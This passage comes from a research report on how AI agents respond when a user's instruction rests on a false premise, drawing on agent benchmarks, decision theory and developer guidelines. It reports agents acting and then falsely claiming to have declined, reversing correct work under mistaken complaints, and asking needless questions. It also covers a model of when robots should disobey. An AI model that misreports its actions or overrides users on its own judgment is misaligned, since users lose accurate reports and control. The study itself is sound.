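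Even the gain of 8 points may be an overestimate. Bao and colleagues gave the simulated user the original, correct goal as well as the faulty request, so that its answers could steer the agent back to that goal. A real user who is wrong about a fact may repeat the mistake, as Mrs Philipp did when Barclays called her. The simulated user had five styles of answering, and success was about 57 per cent with the evasive style, compared with more than 67 per cent with the precise or hurried style.

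On the online services, the option to ask made results worse. Some agents began making formatting errors in tool calls they had previously handled well. Others mistook a technical fault for a problem only the user could solve, and gave up.

Users can also be wrong about how the agent should do its work. In *Assertion-Conditioned Compliance*, Waqas, Golthi and colleagues (2025) added a sentence to a user's message claiming that the agent should call a particular function, which was the wrong one. They tested 11 models that specialise in calling functions or do it well, none of them from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. On average, the models called the wrong function in 36.3 per cent of cases when the user sounded confident and in 27.7 per cent when the user hedged. When a tool's output gave similar bad advice, they followed it in 27.8 per cent of cases.

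Contract law tends to place the risk on a party who knows that its information is limited. For an agent, a user's hedge is a reason to check, and the models did comply less often when the user hedged, though only by about nine points. In the folder tasks, by contrast, a confident claim made agents more careful, but there the folder's record contradicted the claim. Advice about which function to use has no record to check it against, so a model has to rely on its own understanding of the job.

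The models sometimes completed the task even after calling the wrong function. When the bad advice came from a tool, they had followed it in 14.5 per cent of the cases where they still completed the task, and in 57.1 per cent of those where they failed a task they had previously completed. Checking only the final result would therefore miss some unnecessary and possibly risky actions.

### Noticing, telling and stopping

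When a user's premise is false, an AI agent has to notice it, tell the user and refrain from acting on it. Agency law has separate rules for each. Experiments show that agents can do any one of these things and fail at the others, so a score on one is a poor predictor of the others.

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 263 pairs of tasks to test whether agents hold back when they should. The tasks in each pair differ in one respect, which makes one request sound and the other unsound. An agent earns credit for a pair only if it does the sound task and declines or asks about the unsound one. An agent that always acts or always refuses therefore scores zero, and one that decides at random can expect at most 25 per cent.

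Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the 17 models, at 59.5 per cent, just ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4. The average was 45.7. Models did the sound task correctly 80.6 per cent of the time but held back from the unsound one only 59.1 per cent of the time. They were about equally likely to hold back whether the request would change something or only asked for a report, so the risk of doing damage seems to have made little difference.

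The pairs cover eight kinds of problem, including missing details and broken tools. The closest to a false premise is conflicting evidence, where the agent's sources disagree. In one task, a user asks for a briefing on a file that should be the approved 2024 draft of a law. The file's data gives the year as 2024, but an official registry lists the approved version as 2025. Conflicting evidence was the hardest of the eight kinds, with an average score of 28 per cent. The best model scored 40 per cent.

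Many agents that failed had seen the evidence. For the three kinds of problem that become apparent only while the agent is working, 74 per cent of the failures to hold back came after a tool had returned the information that should have stopped the agent. In the folder tasks, MiniMax M2.1 always gave the right count when asked, but still acted on the false claim in 79 per cent of runs.

Liu and colleagues also separated what the agents did from what they told the user. In 17.8 per cent of runs on unsound tasks, the agent stopped without clearly explaining the problem. Stopping protects the file in "Q3 Drafts" but may leave the user believing that the folder is gone. In 19.7 per cent, the agent went ahead without objecting. In another 2.6 per cent (115 runs), it acted and then claimed to have declined. This was the rarest outcome and the most dangerous, because the user has no reason to look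 for the damage. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the user's rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

These figures depend partly on another model, GPT-5.4, which judged each agent's final message. Software also generated the tasks, although three people checked a sample of 100 pairs and each rated at least 94 per cent of the sample as well designed.

Telling the user afterwards can be enough if the action can be undone. Zhao and colleagues gave 13 of the older agents a tool to restore whatever they had cancelled, and several became more likely to act. Of the 12 that acted when a count revealed a second match, 11 mentioned that match in at most half of the runs in which they acted, so the user often wouldn't have known there might be a mistake to undo.

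It also helps to know where an error entered the agent's reasoning. In *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) copied the state of a task just before a risky decision and asked a model only for its next action, which makes failures easier to reproduce. They classified an action as faulty if it was unfaithful to the user's instructions, the agent's own earlier steps or what it could currently observe. Their test situations, some taken from the software repair benchmark SWE-Bench, include unachievable goals and instructions with misleading information that becomes apparent only once the agent starts work. For example, a bug report might blame the wrong file. An agent could make the same bad edit because it never opened the file or because it misread it, and these faults need different fixes. Zhang and colleagues found that such faults persisted in the strongest models of mid-2025,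 and that openly available models trailed proprietary ones by less than they had expected.

Text-only tests can measure whether a model notices a problem and mentions it. Liu and colleagues describe one such test, AbstentionBench, which has 35,000 unanswerable questions, and report that larger models and longer reasoning did not solve the problem of models answering them anyway. Zhao and colleagues cite Su and Cardie (2026), who found that models often recognise an ambiguous question when asked about it but otherwise answer as if it were clear. The worst outcome in such tests is a wrong answer, so they can't show whether a model that writes "this folder contains a file" would go on to delete it.

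### Complaints about work that was right

Sometimes the user makes the mistake after the agent has finished. For example, a coding assistant writes code that passes all its tests, but the user misreads the result and replies that the code is wrong and must be redone. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (Bui, 2026) studied how five of Google's Gemini models react.

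In one experiment, each model judged whether a piece of code met a list of requirements, received a complaint that gave no example of a failure, and judged again. The models reversed 12.2 per cent of their correct judgments that a requirement was met. Their confidence fell by about the same amount whether or not the code was right. A complaint without an example is some evidence of a fault, because users presumably complain more often about bad code than good. But it doesn't show which part is wrong, and the models lowered their assessment of every part.

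When the agents could edit the code, they changed files after 56 to 80 per cent of mistaken complaints, depending on the model. Most of these unnecessary edits wasted work but did not break the code. For two models, Bui reports both edits and broken code on the same tasks, and mistaken complaints led to broken code in 5 and 8 per cent of cases. In one example, an agent rewrote code that had passed all 153 of its tests, and three of them then failed.

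Bui's remedy is to have the agent write down what it has checked, and how confident it is, before it reads the user's reply. With this record and a rule for using it, the models reversed one correct judgment out of 6,130 in the first experiment, and made unnecessary edits after 23 to 50 per cent of mistaken complaints. In a test with finished reports and calculations, 58 per cent were acceptable after the user's comments when agents worked as usual, 89 per cent when they had made the record beforehand, and only 65 per cent when they made it after reading the complaint. Judges who infer the parties' beliefs from the price likewise rely on evidence that predates the dispute.

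Telling the models to stand firm worked less well, because they then resisted correct criticism too. An agent has to distinguish a mistaken user from one who has found a real fault, and an instruction to stand firm doesn't help it do that.

In longer sessions, an agent using the method sometimes copied an earlier mistaken complaint into its record as though it had verified it, much as the assessors adopted Ford's mistake. Bui tested only Gemini models and used simulated users whose mistaken complaints were usually short and vague. A real user may give a detailed and plausible reason for a mistaken complaint.

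### What have newer models overtaken?

The 28 per cent figure for acting on a false claim of emptiness describes older models and no longer holds at all for the three newest models that Zhao and colleagues tested. Nor does the earlier result for a second record that the search counts but doesn't display. However, the three models come from only two companies and ran only some of the tasks. Their mistakes in the retail test also show that they stop only when they have some evidence that gives them a reason to.

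The other studies mostly tested models that their makers have since replaced. The safe-action rate of 29 per cent comes from models such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Waqas and colleagues measured their compliance rates in late 2025, so these results may not hold for current agents. Some of the weaknesses may remain, though, because newer models have not always been better at declining unsound tasks. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, successive Claude and Gemini models improved at this by 13 and 22 points respectively, while later GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at completing sound tasks but worse at declining unsound ones.

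Bui's results show that one company's models can improve unevenly across tasks. On difficult academic questions, the weakest of the five Gemini models gave up 70 per cent of its correct answers under mistaken criticism, and the strongest, Gemini 4.0 Argon, gave up 7.5 per cent. With finished reports, Argon kept all 15 drafts that should have been kept, while the two weakest models spoiled nearly all of theirs. Yet in the coding sessions, Argon made unnecessary edits after 58 per cent of mistaken complaints, slightly more often than the much weaker Gemini 3.5 Flash.

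## How should an AI treat an instruction that rests on a present error?

The experiments count an agent as right if it holds back when a record contradicts the user, though people could reasonably dispute that standard. Once an AI knows that a user is wrong about a present fact, it can follow the instruction as worded, do what the user would want if they knew the truth, or stop, report the error and let the user choose. The best choice depends on the kind of error, when the AI discovers it and how much harm a wrong action would do.

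### Carrying out the words

The main argument for literal obedience is that users can predict it. A person who types a delete command on an ordinary computer knows that it will delete whatever they name, and can build routines that rely on it. If the software sometimes didn't run the command because it estimated that they wanted something else, they would have to check each time whether it had worked. It is also hard to hold an AI to account if it may depart from its instructions whenever the user seems mistaken, because it could excuse almost any departure by saying that the user wouldn't have wanted the instruction followed.

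Following the instruction also leaves the decision with the person who usually knows most about what the instruction is for. For example, someone who calls a folder empty may know that it contains one old template and be speaking loosely. Lord Leggatt's rule for banks in *Philipp* is attractive for the same reason.

The argument is weakest when the AI knows the decisive fact and the user doesn't. Predictability doesn't help the user then, because they expect the AI to delete an empty folder and it will instead delete a file.

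### Doing what an informed user would want

In his 1979 essay "Internal and External Reasons", the philosopher Bernard Williams described a man who wants a gin and tonic and believes the bottle in front of him holds gin, when it holds petrol. Williams asked whether the man has a reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it. He thought it natural to say that the man has no such reason, although the man thinks he does. The false belief would explain why he drank the petrol, but drinking it wouldn't get him what he wants.

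Suppose the man asks a bartender to pour from that bottle. A bartender who knows what is in it should pour the gin from the next shelf instead, and hardly needs to ask. An instruction is usually a means to some further end, and a false belief can lead people to name the wrong means. An AI that serves the underlying aim can also act when nobody is available to answer a question.

The petrol case is easy because nobody wants to drink petrol. But a user who learned that "Q3 Drafts" held a file might want to keep the file, move it or delete it with the folder. To choose correctly, the AI has to work out what the user cares about, and false beliefs make that harder.

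Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, wrote a program that allows for false beliefs. In one example, a person takes a long route past a closed noodle shop to a vegetarian cafe. She may have wanted the cafe all along and taken the long way to avoid the temptation of a donut store, or she may have wanted noodles and not known that the shop was closed.

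The program considers many possible people, each with a set of tastes, beliefs about which places are open, a degree of weakness for temptation and some randomness. It then applies Bayes' rule:

P(θ | *a*) ∝ P(*a* | θ) P(θ)

Here *a* is the route and θ is one possible person. The formula gives θ a higher probability if such a person was plausible to begin with and was likely to take that route. If θ believes the Noodle Shop is open, the route makes most sense if she also likes noodles. If θ doesn't believe it is open, the route is equally likely whatever she thinks of noodles. The researchers also asked 40 people to explain the route in their own words. The people and the program agreed on the three most plausible of four kinds of explanation, and both rated false beliefs above avoiding temptation.

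The folder user makes part of this easier by saying what they believe. But they thought there was no file, so their request gives no evidence of what they would want done with one. An AI that wants to do what the informed user would want must rely on general knowledge, such as that people usually prefer not to lose files.

Language models can be good at tracking beliefs, though Qian, Liu and Ji (2026), in *UserHarness*, found that models reading a story often answer questions about a character's beliefs using facts the character never learned. When the researchers made the models keep separate records of what was true, what each character had observed and what each therefore believed, GPT-5.4's average accuracy on five tests rose by 23 points from 72.6 per cent. But the test questions are mostly about what a character believes, intends or will do next, which is easier to work out than what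 a person would want after learning something new.

An AI that silently does the right thing also leaves the user's false belief in place. If it keeps the file without saying so, the user may tell a client that all the drafts are gone.

### When does disobedience help?

In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues worked out when an AI does better by departing from its orders. In their model, a human gives an order at each step, and a robot, their word for any autonomous system, either follows it or does something else. The value of an action is θᵀφ, where φ lists the action's features and θ gives the weight the human puts on each one. Here θ covers only preferences, unlike the θ in Evans and colleagues' formula. The human knows θ but sometimes gives a poor order, and the robot has to estimate θ from the orders it receives.

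The paper defines the robot's autonomy advantage as

Δ = E[R(robot's action) − R(human's order)]

where R is the value of an action and E is the average over many cases. A robot that always obeys has an advantage of exactly zero. Milli and colleagues proved that if the robot instead picks the best action for its average estimate of θ, its advantage is never negative, and it is positive unless the human always gives the best order. The robot uses every past order in its estimate, so it can often recognise an order that doesn't fit the rest.

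The proof assumes that the robot has the right model of the human. In simulations with ten actions, a robot whose model left out some of the features the human cared about disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that simply obeyed. A robot whose model included extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than it needed to but still did better than the one that simply obeyed. For example, an AI might value files only by how recent they are and whether other copies exist. A user who had to delete client records for privacy reasons would seem confused to that AI, and it would keep preserving files that the user needed to get rid of.

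To test for this, the paper has the robot obey its first ten orders and estimate θ from each one alone. If the list of features is right, each order should nearly always be the best one under the estimate drawn from it, because almost any sensible order is best under some set of preferences. If the orders often fail this test, the list is probably missing a feature and the robot should go on obeying. Milli and colleagues concluded that robots should eventually decide intelligently when to obey, but for now should err on the side of obedience.

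The human in their model makes random slips, but a person with a false belief makes the same error every time. Someone who wrongly thinks a set of folders is empty will order one deletion after another, and a robot that learned from those orders might conclude that the person doesn't care about the files. Evans and colleagues had warned that a program that treats a systematic error as random noise can draw the wrong conclusion about what a person values.

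### Stopping, reporting and letting the user choose

The robot in that model can't ask anything. In the folder case, the AI knows that there is a file but not what the user wants done with it, so it can send a short message to tell the user about the file and ask. The user is then in much the same position as a party to a voidable contract who has learned the true facts.

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) offers a reason to report the error beyond getting a better outcome. It defines human agency as a person's capacity to shape their future deliberately through action. An assistant that supports agency will typically follow instructions closely, according to the paper, but a misinformed user may be working against their own goals. Correcting the user can therefore support their agency even though it contradicts them. On this view, the error is worth reporting even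 if the user repeats the instruction, because they then give it knowing the facts.

A voidable contract stands until the affected party sets it aside, whereas an AI that stops leaves the task undone until the user confirms it. Stopping is usually safer, since a delayed deletion does less harm than a mistaken one, but it can do more harm when, for example, an insurance policy is about to expire. Stopping should therefore mean leaving things in the state that is easiest to change later, which sometimes requires the AI to act.

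### What developers ask of their models

In *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), Anthropic distinguishes helpfulness from "naive instruction-following or pleasing the user". It wants its Claude models to show care for people's "deep interests and intentions", which favours doing what an informed user would want. But it also wants them to treat users as "intelligent adults who are capable of determining what is good for them", which favours telling users the facts and letting them decide. A model can follow both by using the user's likely intentions to notice a problem and then letting the user decide how to resolve it.

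An update to OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, on 18 August 2026 "clarifies how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises", according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). The October 2025 edition, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), gave the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. To avoid such errors, OpenAI wanted the assistant to "reason about which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent and goals" and to ask questions where appropriate. In that example the assistant misunderstands the user, who has no facts wrong. But the advice also applies well to false premises, because an assistant should check an assumption before taking an action that is right only if the assumption is true.

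### Four kinds of error

How far the three answers differ depends on the error. The following sorting into four cases is this report's own.

In the first case, the object of the instruction does not exist. A user asks an AI to delete "Q3 Drafts", but there is no such folder. Even a strictly obedient AI can only say so. It might wrongly pick a substitute, such as "Q3 Draft Contracts", because the name is close. An informed user might want that folder deleted, or might be glad to hear that someone had already removed the right one. These possibilities call for opposite actions, so the AI should report what it found and change nothing. It also shouldn't report success just because the folder the user wanted gone is already absent.

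In the second case, someone has already done the task. A user says, "Pay the plumber's £600 invoice", but their partner paid it on Monday. If the AI follows the instruction, the plumber is paid twice. The AI should first compare the invoice numbers, because the plumber may have come twice and charged the same amount each time. If they match, an informed user plainly wouldn't want to pay again, so the AI can skip the payment without asking and say that the invoice was settled on Monday. If repeating the task does no harm, as when a user asks to turn off heating that is already off, almost any response will do.

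In the third case, the object exists but differs from what was assumed in a way that matters. Examples are the folder with a file in it and Rose, the supposedly barren cow. The three answers differ most here, because the AI can follow the instruction exactly, doing so may cause a serious loss, and the request gives little evidence of what the user would want. Unless the difference is trivial, the AI should stop and ask.

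In the last case, the user is wrong only about the reason for the request. A user writes, "Book a table at the Italian place on Friday. It's Dana's birthday," but the calendar lists her birthday a week later. The restaurant has a table, and the booking would be exactly what the user asked for. The birthday is only the user's motive, like the race for the man who hired a cab to the Derby in *Krell*, but the AI, unlike the cab's owner, wouldn't lose a fare if the plan changed. Since people can usually cancel a table without charge, the AI can book it and mention the date at once. If the user had asked for a non-refundable flight to the party, the AI should mention the date before booking.

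A mistake about the reason for an instruction can be serious. The landlady who wanted to cancel her insurance described the policy and the house correctly, and was wrong only about the sale that gave her a reason to cancel. So the sorting shows where to expect trouble, but the AI still has to consider whether the user would want the act if they knew the truth, and how hard it would be to reverse.

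### Before, during and after

Suppose a user says, "Cancel my Tuesday flight and put me on Wednesday's. There are plenty of seats," but the Wednesday flight is full. If the AI checks Wednesday's flight before canceling Tuesday's, it can report the problem while the user still has a seat on Tuesday.

If the AI cancels the Tuesday booking before checking the premise, it discovers the error midway, when stopping and continuing would both do some harm. The user now has no flight. If the airline will restore the booking for free, the AI should probably restore it immediately, because someone else may take the seat while the user reads a message. The user probably wants this, since it only returns them to where they started. If restoring the booking costs money, or other flights would suit the user just as well, the AI should explain the situation and ask. It could have avoided the problem by checking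 every premise before the first step that is hard to reverse.

An AI may also learn the truth only after it has finished. Say it deletes "Q3 Drafts", then sees in a log that the folder held a file. The system will keep the file in a bin for thirty days. The AI should tell the user straight away and offer to restore it. Restoring the file without asking is less clearly right than restoring the flight, because some people delete things for privacy. If the bin will instead empty in ten minutes and the user doesn't reply, the AI should restore the file, since the user can delete it again. Even if the file can't be recovered, the user needs to know, because a colleague may still have a copy.

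### The look-or-ask rule

Zhao and colleagues turned the third answer into a rule. An agent may take an action *a* only if every claim φ behind the instruction meets at least one of three conditions:

σ ⊆ φ, or φ ∈ *Q*ₐ ∩ *V*ₐ, or φ ∈ *D*ₐ

The symbol σ stands for all the states of the world that fit what the agent has observed. The first condition holds if the claim is true in all of those states, for example when the agent lists the folder and finds it empty. The second holds if the agent has raised the claim with the user as an open question and the user has either settled it in favour of the action or authorised the action as it stands. The third holds if the agent has told the user about the claim while the user can still undo the action.

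The user's original assurance meets none of these conditions. "It is empty" is a claim for the agent to check, and the agent can't treat it as the answer to a question the agent never asked. If the agent finds a file, it can no longer satisfy the first condition, so it must either get the user's authority or make the deletion reversible and promptly tell the user about the file. The time limit in the third condition is strict, so if the bin keeps files for thirty days, a message on the thirty-first is too late.

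The rule draws on a linguistic theory of what speakers take for granted. Zhao and colleagues quote the philosopher David Lewis, who observed that listeners supply a missing assumption "provided that nobody objects". For an AI agent, a record that shows one file can serve as the objection.

The rule is attractive partly because an auditor can apply it to a log of what the agent looked at, asked and disclosed. But it requires the agent to deal with every claim behind an instruction and provides no way to list them, and any instruction rests on a great many. Deleting a folder, for example, assumes that the user has the right to delete it, that no colleague is working in it and that no court has ordered the company to preserve it. Zhao and colleagues tested only two kinds of claim, neither of them about ownership or authority. In practice a developer would have to limit the rule to claims that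 would change the user's mind if they were false.

### What is a question worth?

Other researchers have proposed that an agent weigh the value of each question against the trouble of asking it. Zhao and colleagues point out that their own rule instead requires the agent to look or ask, however small the chance of error.

A calculation with invented numbers shows when asking first is better than acting at once. Suppose that a right act gains 1, a wrong one loses 50 and asking loses 0.2, and let *p* be the chance that the act is wrong. Acting at once is then worth (1 − *p*) − 50*p* on average. If the user's answer is always reliable, asking first is worth (1 − *p*) − 0.2, because the AI acts only when the act is right. Asking is better when 50*p* is greater than 0.2, so when the chance of error exceeds 0.4 per cent. This threshold is the loss from asking divided by the loss from a wrong act.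 If the user can undo the act, and this cuts the loss to 2, the threshold rises to 10 per cent.

Looking is usually much less of a burden than asking. If the burden of listing the folder is 0.01, the AI should list it whenever the chance of a harmful error is above 0.02 per cent, or one in 5,000. The two approaches therefore lead to nearly the same decisions about irreversible acts that an AI can check in a second.

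The two rules differ when only the user can settle the point and errors are rare. If 10,000 users make such a request and ten are mistaken, asking them all costs 2,000 and prevents losses of 500, so a cost rule lets the AI act without asking. The look-or-ask rule requires it to ask all 10,000. The cost rule has the lower total cost, but ten people lose something valuable to spare the others an interruption.

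The cost rule also requires the AI to tell a 0.1 per cent chance from a 1 per cent chance, and it will rarely have the evidence to do so. This is a good reason to follow a fixed rule for irreversible acts and use the cost rule for the rest. Anthropic similarly usually prefers good judgment to rules, but thinks clear rules make most sense where errors are severe or there is reason to doubt individual judgment.

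The thresholds of 0.4 and 10 per cent assume that the user answers the AI's question correctly. A mistaken user may not, as when Mrs Philipp confirmed her payments because she still believed the fraudster. The next table gives the range of *p* in which asking is the best choice, first if the answer is always right and then if half of all mistaken users confirm the instruction anyway. Below that range the AI should act at once, and above it the AI does better on average by not acting.

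| Loss from a wrong act | Answer always right | Half of mistaken users confirm |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.4% to 80% | 0.8% to 3.1% |
| 2 | 10% to 80% | 20% to 40% |

When answers are unreliable and the possible loss is large, asking is worthwhile only in a narrow range of cases, so the wording of the question matters a lot. An AI that asks "Are you sure?" gives the user nothing new to think about. If it asks "The folder contains 'Signed lease.pdf'. Should I delete that too?", the user learns the fact they had wrong. The answer must also be able to settle the doubt. In the retail test, two of the newest models made 14 changes to an account after raising a doubt about it. Ten of the changes followed an answer that didn't distinguish between the two customers, and none followed an answer that did.

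### Too many questions

An AI that stops for every doubt would be tiresome to use. Sturgeon and colleagues count clarifying questions in an assistant's favour, but they accept that experienced users may know a request is ambiguous and prefer the best available answer to a delay. Anthropic also doesn't want help that is "watered-down, hedge-everything, refuse-if-in-doubt". Too many questions can also make users' answers worse, because people who see a confirmation box twenty times a day stop reading it.

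The look-or-ask rule doesn't justify all of these questions. Mistral Large 3, an older model that Zhao and colleagues tested, carried out only 8 per cent of the requests for which the search had listed the one matching record. Its questions were unnecessary because the evidence had already settled every claim.

Often the AI can search for the answer instead of asking the user. In *Action Verification Through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents*, Oh, Heo and colleagues (2026) had an agent try to prove itself wrong before each action that would change something. The agent predicts what the action will achieve, lists specific ways it could be mistaken, and then checks them by reading records. It has to write the list before it looks, so that it can't choose only the doubts it expects to dismiss. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to split a dinner bill among the people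 who attended. The agent could confirm both the amount and the guest list and still charge someone who had cancelled by message.

The method completed 84.7 per cent of the harder tasks in AppWorld, a simulated set of phone and web applications, compared with 69.8 per cent for the best competing method. This suggests that an agent can find many errors if it looks for evidence against its plan. But the method lets an action proceed when no record can settle a remaining doubt, whereas the look-or-ask rule would require the agent to ask the user. It seems sensible to combine the two by having the agent run Oh and colleagues' checks first and ask the user only if an important doubt remains.

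### Whose mistake, and whose risk?

The AI may be the one who is mistaken. Its file count may be out of date, or may include a hidden system file that no person would regard as content. If the AI silently decides what the user really wants, its error ends up in the result, as it did for the robot with missing features. A report gives the user a chance to catch the error if it includes the evidence. "The folder lists one file, changed yesterday" lets the user reply that the index is stale, while "The folder isn't empty, so I can't delete it" is more likely to start an argument. If the user has heard the evidence and still wants the folder deleted, the AI should normally comply, because it has nothing else to add.

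The user may also know that they could be wrong and have decided to take the risk, as in conscious ignorance. A user who admits they haven't looked inside the folder hasn't claimed that it is empty, so the AI has no claim to check. Stopping them would replace their judgment about their own files with the AI's. But people accept risk only up to a certain size. If the folder of old drafts turns out to hold the only signed copy of a lease, the user probably didn't have such a document in mind when they said not to bother looking, so it is still worth asking them about it.
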